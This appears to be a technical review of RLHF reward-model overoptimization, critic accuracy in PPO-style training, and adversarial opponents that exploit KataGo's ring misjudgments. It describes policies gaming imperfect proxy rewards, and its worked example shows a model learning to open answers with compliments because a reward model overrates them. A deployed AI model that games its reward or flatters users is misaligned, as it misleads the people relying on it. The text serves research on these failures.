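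After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains these two layers to score the first above the second. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores further apart. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

The labels come from the reward model's own scores, so an overrated answer that ranks first will count as a good example, and the update can reinforce the mistake. R2M can improve the reward model only if the hidden states contain information about quality that the original scores don't reflect.

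Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. These are the win rates, in percent, on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge:

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.6 | 15.8 |
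| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 30.2 | 26.0 |
| Reward model given extra training first | 32.2 | 27.4 |
| Updating only the output layer | 31.8 | 27.0 |
| Hidden states without updates | 27.4 | 20.5 |
| Full R2M | 38.2 | 31.2 |

When random noise replaced the hidden states, the win rate for Llama fell to 26.4 percent, so the policy's states seem to provide useful information. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent after training with Qwen and to 78.6 percent after training with Llama. Answers were also slightly shorter than with ordinary RLOO, so the higher win rates did not come from longer answers.

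Part of the gain could come from the wider spread of scores, since Razin and colleagues found that low variance slows training. But R2M also raised Llama's win rate with GRPO, from 32.6 to 39.4 percent, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretching of the scores. Huang and colleagues do not track a gold score during training, so their results show that R2M produces better policies on these benchmarks, but not how far it delays or prevents overoptimization.

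### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

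The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. Putting this expression into the usual reward model loss yields a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy thus doubles as a reward model, and errors in the implied rewards are directly errors in its behavior.

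In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using seven penalty strengths for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

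With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied rewards had no clear relationship with the win rate.

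Rafailov and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, any trained policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes DPO's loss. One such policy gives A and B half the time each. Another almost always gives C, which appears in no comparison, so the data leave its probability undetermined. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model can make a similar mistake about C, but the policy still has to produce C during training before it can learn to favor it.

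In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability toward sequences outside the data. This supports the explanation, though it does not show how much of the decline in the summarization models has the same cause.

### How well the curves hold up

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves with different models. For best-of-n with clean labels, however, the decline was hard to see even with 12,500 candidates, so they added label noise to make it visible. The point where more optimization becomes harmful can therefore lie beyond the range that is practical to test.

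Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning to GPT-4 win rates and found that its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but not the logarithmic formula in particular.

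Not every imperfect proxy produces that shape. Wahi describes theoretical work from 2025 by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true reward under inference-time selection can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. To see how it can recover, suppose 89.9 percent of a model's answers are mediocre (true reward 0.5), 10 percent are bad (true reward 0), and 0.1 percent are excellent (true reward 1). The proxy ranks excellent answers first but wrongly ranks bad answers above mediocre ones. The average true reward is 0.45 without selection and 0.05 for the best of 30, because a bad answer usually wins. For the best of 1,000 it is 0.63, because the candidates then often include an excellent answer. An experiment that stopped at 30 candidates would miss this recovery.

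Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest replication, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score the proxy reached.

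This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, a relationship with data size that Gao and colleagues had left open. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, but for the larger proxies with clean labels, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was statistically significant. The returns to data are therefore small, since multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

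Aouad and colleagues also prove a bound with this form. If the true scores of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a policy with KL divergence $K$ can improve the average score by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, it equals 6.4, a divergence that best-of-n reaches with about 1,600 candidates. Beyond that point, further optimization cannot raise the bound.

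The bound limits how high the true score can peak but does not explain why it falls afterward. In the proof that policies can come close to the bound, the proxy is the expected true score given the data. Optimizing this ideal proxy harder never lowers the average true score, so the decline in real experiments must come from imperfect proxies.

The data experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so increasing the total from 600 to 300,000 comparisons also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. Some of the improvement may be due to the greater variety of prompts. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at 8,192 candidates, the recorded peak was too low.

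Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers or reweighted them to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty, without training any policies by reinforcement learning. They leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work. Lambert describes a similar pattern in ordinary RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps rising while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

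## Measurements of value networks against repeated rollouts

A critic's error is easier to measure than a reward model's because researchers can find the true value by running the policy more times, without human judgment. They stop the policy at a state, run it from there many times, and average the returns. Each of these runs is called a rollout, and the average is the state's Monte Carlo value. The critic's error is the difference between its prediction and this value.

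Language models suit repeated rollouts because their states are just text. Given a prompt and the first half of an answer, the model can write the second half any number of times, whereas a physical robot cannot return exactly to an earlier state.

The Monte Carlo value has an error of its own. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy succeeds from some state with probability $p$. The reward of a single rollout then has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $K$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

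$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Rollouts | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ | Standard error at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The difference between two Monte Carlo values has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either value. With 16 rollouts per state, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, too large to reliably detect a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. The noise also inflates a critic's measured squared error by $p(1-p)/K$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of success and $K$ is the number of rollouts per state. With 16 rollouts this can reach 0.016, so even a perfect critic would appear to make some errors.

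### An early check on simulated robots

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the critics of PPO and of TRPO, an earlier method that PPO simplifies. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, the value networks fitted their training targets well, even on held-out data, but their predictions differed from actual returns by about 50 percent. This can happen because bootstrapped targets contain the previous critic's mistakes. Part of the 50 percent may be chance variation in the returns, which no critic could predict.

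Ilyas and colleagues tested how these errors affected the policy's updates by estimating the policy gradient from several separate batches and measuring how closely the estimates agreed. The estimates agreed much more closely when they used a baseline fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy than when they used the agent's own value network. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 pairs, the value network improved agreement only slightly over using no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the value network.

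A very inaccurate critic was far better than none in these tasks. This result does not show whether language models need a critic, because GRPO also uses a baseline, the average score of the group.

### Rollouts in place of a critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that PPO's critics often misjudged partial solutions to mathematics problems. When the critics compared alternative next steps, they barely beat chance. The researchers' own method, VinePPO, drops the critic and uses Monte Carlo values during training. It divides each answer into reasoning steps, runs $K$ rollouts from the start of each step, and gives every token in the step the advantage

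$$\hat A_t = \hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s_t)$$

For the last step, the actual reward replaces the next value. The extra rollouts are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

With four rollouts per state and a success probability of $p = 0.5$, the difference between the value estimates before and after a step has a standard error of 0.35. This is larger than the effect of most steps, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found hardly change the chance of success. But unlike a critic's bias, this noise averages out over many samples.

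The experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and two problem sets, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO and the critic-free methods, and it passed their best results in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. Because VinePPO kept the settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO and changed only the advantage estimates, these results are strong evidence that better value estimates lead to a better policy.

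The computation needed for repeated rollouts grows quickly with answer length, because longer answers have more steps and each rollout takes longer. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bringing Value Models Back* that VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much computation per training iteration as PPO, assuming four rollouts per segment and answers of about 2,000 tokens. This gives researchers a reason to improve the value network rather than replace it with rollouts.

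One of the critic's faults comes from how it is initialized. A critic is usually a copy of the language model or the reward model with a new output layer. An untrained output layer contains no information about the policy's chances of success, and a reward model is trained to score finished answers, not to predict how unfinished ones will turn out. The policy's first updates therefore depend on values that have little to do with its actual chances. Shan and colleagues describe how VC-PPO, a method from 2025, reduces this initialization bias by first training the critic on the returns of the frozen starting policy.

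VC-PPO also sets $\lambda = 1$ when it trains the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward would make up only 0.6 percent of the training target for a token 100 places earlier, and the rest would come from the critic's own estimates. Shan and colleagues adopted both remedies but still did not get an accurate critic.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, identified an error that persists throughout training, which they call value flattening. Within a single answer, the true chance of success can rise or fall sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction barely changes or even moves in the wrong direction.

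They trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. To measure values, they took 64 answers and ran 128 to 256 rollouts from points spaced every 5 percent of each answer's length. They chose the plotted examples for their large jumps, so the plots exaggerate the typical mismatch between the Monte Carlo values and the critic's predictions. But a broader comparison of adjacent points also shows that the Monte Carlo values change by widely varying amounts while the critic's predictions barely change. With this many rollouts, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.06, so noise cannot explain the large jumps.

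Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. Let $m$ be the critic's average prediction over the answer. Its error at position $t$ then splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(s_t) - R = (m - R) + \big(\hat V(s_t) - m\big)$$

Squaring this and averaging over positions produces a cross term, but it vanishes because the deviations from the average sum to zero. What remains is

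$$\mathrm{mean}_t\Big[\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2\Big] = (m - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t\big[\hat V(s_t)\big]$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions across positions in the answer. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 over three positions and the answer is correct. A critic that predicts these values exactly has a loss of $0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31$, while one that predicts 0.5 at every position has a loss of 0.25.

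Even with the variance term, correct predictions have a lower loss in the long run than flat ones. Suppose every answer starts with a 0.5 chance of success, and the next step raises it to 0.8 in half the answers and lowers it to 0.2 in the others. Averaged over all answers and both positions, the correct predictions have a loss of 0.205, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5. The variance term adds 0.0225 to the loss of the correct predictions, but their average for each answer is closer to the outcome, which lowers the loss by more. *Start Classifying* (2026), which studies a different loss for critics, likewise notes that squared error leads to the correct values in principle. The variance term can still hinder a critic that learns from limited data.

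Limited data can also push a critic toward flat predictions, because it can bring its loss on the training answers to zero by predicting each answer's final outcome at every position. The PPO critic moved in this direction during training. Its predictions separated successful answers from failed ones more accurately, but varied less within each answer.

Li and colleagues also found that the critic represents neighboring states, which differ by just one token, almost identically, and that the gradients for these states are similar. Training on every token therefore adds up many nearly identical updates, which can move the predictions for neighboring states closer together.

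The researchers also tested a critic on a task without language. In the maze FrozenLake, an agent on slippery ice tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. When the researchers enlarged the maze but kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. Flattening therefore also occurs outside language models, but a critic in a larger maze may see each square less often, and ordinary undertraining could produce the same result.

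### Training the critic at three positions

The remedy, called SP³O, computes the critic's loss only at the tokens 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through each answer. For answers of at least 6,144 tokens, it adds a fourth position at 95 percent. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's loss does not change.

Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the critic's squared error by 36 percent at the first position, 11 percent at the second and 21 percent at the third. These errors were calculated after subtracting each answer's average, so they reflect only how well the critic tracks changes in value within an answer. The new critic was trained on the same three positions, so its advantage could be smaller elsewhere.

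The policies improved too. These are average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics tests and six tests of general reasoning:

| Model and tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 17.95 | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| 4 billion parameters, general | 19.26 | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 23.58 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
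| 8 billion parameters, general | 38.21 | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

Li and colleagues show that changing only the critic's loss made the critic more accurate and improved the policy. The link between the two improvements is less direct, because at $\lambda = 1$ the critic's errors mostly add noise to the policy gradient rather than bias it. The smaller model's updates varied less with SP³O, as expected if the new critic reduced noise.

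A further experiment casts doubt on the explanation for flattening. With the three positions placed at random, the smaller model scored 36.59 on the mathematics tests, slightly below ordinary PPO, compared with 44.65 for fixed positions at 20, 50 and 80 percent. Three random positions in a long answer are rarely close together, so random placement should also have removed most of the redundant updates. But if the positions change from answer to answer, their loss is on average the same as the loss over all positions, so it still pushes the predictions to be flat. Fixing the positions seems to matter at least as much as reducing their number.

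Three, four or eight positions worked better than 16 or 64, which lowered the results nearly to the level of ordinary PPO. Adding the extra position near the end of long answers raised the score from 44.10 to 45.57 and reduced the rate of repetitive text from 18.3 to 1.1 percent, so some of the benefit may come from preventing repetition late in the answer.

### Larger critics and critics that reason

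To test whether critics are simply too small, Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The test set contained 14,190 partial answers to 1,024 problems, with 16 rollouts from each partial answer.

All five sizes had similar errors, and at every size the result depended heavily on the seed. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, so poor settings are a less likely explanation.

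They suggest that an ordinary critic cannot do enough computation in sequence, because it reads the text once and passes it through a fixed number of layers to output a number. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values such a network cannot compute at any practical size, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit. However, the theorem does not establish that partial solutions to ordinary mathematics problems are as hard to evaluate as these specially constructed problems.

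The proposed alternative is a generative critic, a language model that reasons in writing about a partial answer and then gives it a score from 0 to 10. Divided by 10, the score is the predicted chance of success $\hat v$. If the policy's answer then earns a reward $r$, the critic earns

$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

On average, this is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success. The critic's prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which policy will finish the solution. Even GPT-5, a much stronger model but not trained as a critic, had a mean squared error of 0.129 with this information and 0.164 without it. The trained generative critic's error was 0.051.

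Generative critics had lower errors than ordinary ones at every size, improved as they got larger, and varied much less between seeds. On the original kind of problem, the error fell 20 percent, from 0.0666 to 0.0531. Both figures include noise from the 16 rollouts used to measure them, so the critic's real error fell by somewhat more than 20 percent. On problems from the AIME competition, which are harder than most of the training problems, the error fell 52.5 percent.

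The researchers also had the critics choose the best of several possible next segments, using 32 rollouts for each segment to determine which was really best:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100 percent here, because the rollouts sometimes rank the wrong segment highest. Still, the ordinary critic's results are close enough to chance to support Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding.

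Shan and colleagues give solid evidence of a better critic but only suggestive evidence that it produced a better policy. After 200 training steps, the policy from a single run with the generative critic averaged 51.90 percent on six mathematics tests. Three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.85 percent, and the best reached 51.23. The generative critic method also used about 2.1 times as much computation as VC-PPO over all of training, so the comparison does not show which is better with equal computation.

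### Categories, reference solutions and ensembles

A categorical critic keeps the ordinary one-pass design but changes the loss. In *Start Classifying*, the critic divides the range of possible returns into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. The training target spreads its probability over the bins around the observed return. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value, and the policy's side of the algorithm is unchanged.

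One study compared categorical and ordinary critics on partial answers to AIME problems, using 256 rollouts from each partial answer. The categorical critic's Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, was 19.4 percent lower. The difference was greatest where the policy's chance of success was between 0 and 0.5. In that range the categorical critic scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic scored 0.296, mainly because the ordinary critic was too optimistic.

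The policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.88 to 18.74 percent. A policy trained with a critic that used only two categories, success and failure, scored 15.50 percent, so classification alone does not explain the gain. The paper shows that its critic is more accurate and its policy better, but not that the critic's accuracy is the only reason the policy improved.

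The paper also reports that the ordinary critic's negative advantages were 2.6 times as large as its positive ones, while the categorical critic's were about equal. The comparison with rollouts is better evidence of accuracy than equal sizes are. If a critic is right on average, its positive and negative advantages cancel out over all attempts, so their average sizes are equal only when half the attempts succeed.

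Another way to make prediction easier is to give the critic information that the policy lacks. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the critic the solved grid while a language model worked on a Sudoku. When the task was to predict what programs do, they gave the critic the three other answers in the group and their rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the extra information does not bias the policy gradient as long as it does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. The solved grid meets this condition, but the rest of the policy's own answer does not.

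With two or three seeds per setting, training with these critics led to higher rewards than training with ordinary critics in all four settings, and higher rewards than using the group average as the baseline in the three settings that included it. The critics also explained more of the variation in final rewards, and both improvements were largest on Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues did not check the critics against repeated rollouts, but they changed only what the critic could see, so the higher rewards are evidence that a better baseline leads to a better policy.

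They also found that a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 can help. On a set of reasoning puzzles, $\lambda = 0.999888$ gave higher rewards than 1 with both kinds of critic. At this value, the final reward keeps 40 percent of its weight across 8,192 tokens, whereas at 0.95 it would keep practically none. Lowering $\lambda$ adds some of the critic's bias, but this can evidently be worthwhile if it removes enough noise.

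Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, used two critics much smaller than the policy and averaged their predictions. Adding a second critic did little by itself because the two made nearly identical predictions, having started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same answers. Training each critic on a different half of the answers to every problem made the two differ enough to be useful. The full method improved on PPO by more than 6 percent for a policy with 4 billion parameters and by about 3 percent for policies with 8 and 14 billion.

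Averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one, which is what TD3 does. That makes sense because PPO's targets involve no maximum over actions. Larger critics also led to better policies in these experiments. Shan and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from size, but they measured the error of one critic for a frozen policy rather than the score of a policy trained with two critics.

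The full method also ignores the advantages of the 20 percent of states where the critics agree most, and stops encouraging varied choices in the 20 percent where they agree least. Each change improved results by several points in separate tests. Liu and colleagues therefore show that the whole method produces a better policy, but not how much of the gain comes from more accurate values.

### Training without a critic

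GRPO avoids all these errors by having no critic. Shan and colleagues estimate that it needs about 60% as much computation per iteration as PPO. It also loses little accuracy compared with PPO using an ordinary critic. On mathematics tests, PPO scored 1.7 points below GRPO with the smaller of the two models Li and colleagues trained and 0.6 points above it with the larger. VC-PPO's average was 0.9 points above GRPO's. In *Start Classifying*, PPO scored 0.1 points below DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

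What GRPO gives up is any distinction between the tokens of an answer. Suppose an answer starts with a 0.5 chance of success, a mistake lowers this to 0.2, a correction raises it to 0.9, and the final result is correct. If half the group's answers are correct, the three methods assign these advantages, before any normalization:

| Method | Mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | +0.5 | +0.5 |
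| Perfect critic, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Differences between true values, as in VinePPO | −0.3 | +0.7 |

All three are right on average, because answers containing the mistake fail more often and training then makes the mistake less likely. But the group average needs more samples to separate the mistake from the correction. A perfect critic at $\lambda = 1$ would help only to a limited extent. With rewards of 0 and 1, it can never give a negative advantage to a step in a correct answer, so it changes only how much credit each step gets.

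A larger group of answers makes the average more precise, but the error shrinks slowly. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that going from 8 to 16 answers reduces the standard error of the baseline from 0.19 to 0.13. Even an exact average would give the value only at the start of the answer, not at later states. Large groups also slow training, which has to wait for the slowest answer.

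Venkatraman and colleagues combine the two baselines, starting with the group average and giving the critic more weight as its reward predictions improve. They compute each batch's weight from earlier batches so that the batch's own rewards do not bias the gradient. The combined baseline did better than the ordinary critic in all four of their tests. It beat the group average in two and matched it in one, but fell short on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did much worse than the group average.

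In at least one case, adding a critic made the trained model both less accurate and slower. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in several tokens of a block at once, to be both accurate and fast. Training without a critic raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 88.9 to 90.3 percent, while training with one lowered it to 80.7 percent. The model trained with a critic also produced fewer tokens per step, 5.14 compared with 5.58 without one.

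Hu and colleagues suspect that filling in many tokens at once changes the state too abruptly for a critic to estimate values accurately, and that its errors then build up along the answer and reverse the sign of some advantages. But they report using $\lambda = 1$, at which the errors from later states cancel. Another possible cause is the loss of the group-based advantages, which put accuracy and speed on a common scale. Removing that scaling without adding a critic lowered accuracy to 85.3 percent. Rollouts from partly finished answers could test whether the critic was inaccurate, but Hu and colleagues leave these measurements to future work.

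## Observations of finished systems: Go programs and chat assistants

A policy distilled from choices that a flawed value model helped make can keep making the same mistakes after developers correct the value model or stop using it.

### How an overrated option becomes a habit

Language-model developers sometimes repeat rejection sampling in rounds, each time training the model on the new answers that the reward model scores highest. Researchers call this expert iteration, or distilled best-of-n when the aim is for a single answer to match the quality of best-of-n selection.

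Suppose a model opens 10 percent of its answers with a compliment to the user. Compliments don't improve an answer, but the reward model overrates them so much that it always scores an answer with one above an answer without one. If the reward model picks the best of four answers to each prompt, the pick has a compliment unless all four answers lack one, so $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34 percent, of the picks have one. If the model learns to imitate the picks exactly, its own rate rises to 34 percent after one round, 81 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three.

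Deleting the reward model at this point does not remove the habit, which is now in the policy's weights. Even a corrected reward model, which always prefers answers without compliments, is slow to undo it. At first, all four answers usually contain a compliment, so there is rarely an alternative to select. The compliment rate falls only to 99.5 percent after one round and 92.7 percent after three, and it is still 30 percent after five.

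### How AlphaZero-style programs learn

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by playing against itself, and many strong Go programs use the same method.

A neural network takes the position as input. Its policy head gives a probability for each move, and its value head, a critic, estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) compares the policy network to a human player's intuition and the search to playing out moves in one's head.

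The search builds a tree of positions. Starting from the current one, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a new position. The value head scores that position, and the program averages the score into $\hat Q$ for every move on the path. $N$ counts visits, which are passes through a position or move. The first term favors moves that have scored well so far. The second, with a constant $c$, favors moves that have a high policy probability but few visits.

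The policy head learns to imitate the result of this search, typically each move's share of the visits, while the value head learns to predict who won the game. If the value head overrates a move, the search visits it more often. The policy head then learns to give that move a higher probability, which biases the next search further toward it.

Search can correct an error by reaching positions that the value head evaluates correctly. If the value head misses a trap from three moves away but not from one move away, searching two moves deeper can reveal it. But the search may need many visits before it tries a reply to which the policy head assigns a low probability. Suppose $c = 1$ and the untried reply's initial value estimate is 0.5 below the leading move's. The search first tries the reply after roughly 2,500 visits if its policy probability is 1 percent, and after roughly 250,000 if it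 is 0.1 percent.

The results of new games can also correct an error if the opponent punishes the overrated move. In self-play, the opponent is the same network, so if the network cannot find the moves that would capture a weak group, neither player will. The player with the weak group may then keep winning, and the results will support the value head's mistaken estimate.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

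In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found errors of this kind in KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. They trained opponents against a frozen copy of it. The opponents could use KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights.

The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with.

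In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although in every game its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86. The opponent's network predicted the final scores almost exactly, so neural networks can evaluate these positions accurately if they have trained on them.

A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones that links back to itself, then surrounds the ring and captures it. These are its results against the unprotected KataGo:

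| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's opponent plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the opponent's method from its game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

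To test the effect of search more directly, the researchers took ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each the last point at which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but it ranked a winning move first in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

In those games, KataGo played an early version of the opponent. The final version had also trained against KataGo with much more search, and its traps were harder to find. On average, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

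### Value error or policy error

In most of the lost games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 percent and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo could have saved its ring and won easily until move 189. Until then, 99 percent was reasonable for a player who would go on to defend the ring, but far too high for KataGo's own play against this opponent. After move 189, it was too high even for a player who tried to defend the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo's estimate staying high many moves after the game was irreversibly lost.

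The value head was therefore badly wrong, but its errors may not have caused the losing moves. Without search, the policy head alone chooses the moves, and KataGo lost every game that way. With search, accurate values would count against any line in which the ring dies, but the policy head influences which lines the search examines. The two heads also share most of the network, so a single fault could cause errors in both.

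David Wu, KataGo's developer, describes evidence of a shared fault in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Editing a position to break the ring removed the misjudgment, even if the inner group remained surrounded. When KataGo's training began to include ring positions, both the policy and the value predictions changed dramatically for many of them.

The edited positions are a controlled test, and they provide good evidence that the ring triggers the error. Wu's explanation is more speculative. He suspects the network adds up a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone, so it counts the same liberties several times in a ring.

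An experimenter could separate the two kinds of error by building one program with a value head retrained on ring positions and the old policy head, and another with the old value head and a retrained policy head, then testing both against the same opponent. Neither this study nor the later work on defenses includes that comparison. The policy head may have learned its mistakes by imitating searches that relied on wrong values, or it may have had too few examples of rings to learn from. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1 percent of games.

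### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions with such rings. The results of these games corrected the known error, and the original opponent eventually lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. But after the opponent was trained further, it won 47 percent of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

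Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new opponents against each defended program, with these results:

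| Defended program | Its visits per move | Win rate of a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent that won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won 27 percent at 65,536. The opponent that won 81 percent after nine rounds of defense won only 4 percent when the program used 4,096 visits. Training that opponent still took less than 5 percent as much computation as training the defended program.

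With at least a modest amount of search, the program trained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games against opponents it had already played. New game results can therefore correct errors in situations that occur during training, but these corrections carried over poorly to other rings that human players find no harder. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that fights around rings vary in so many ways, such as the size of the ring and the liberties of each group, that an opponent needs to find only one or two of many flaws.

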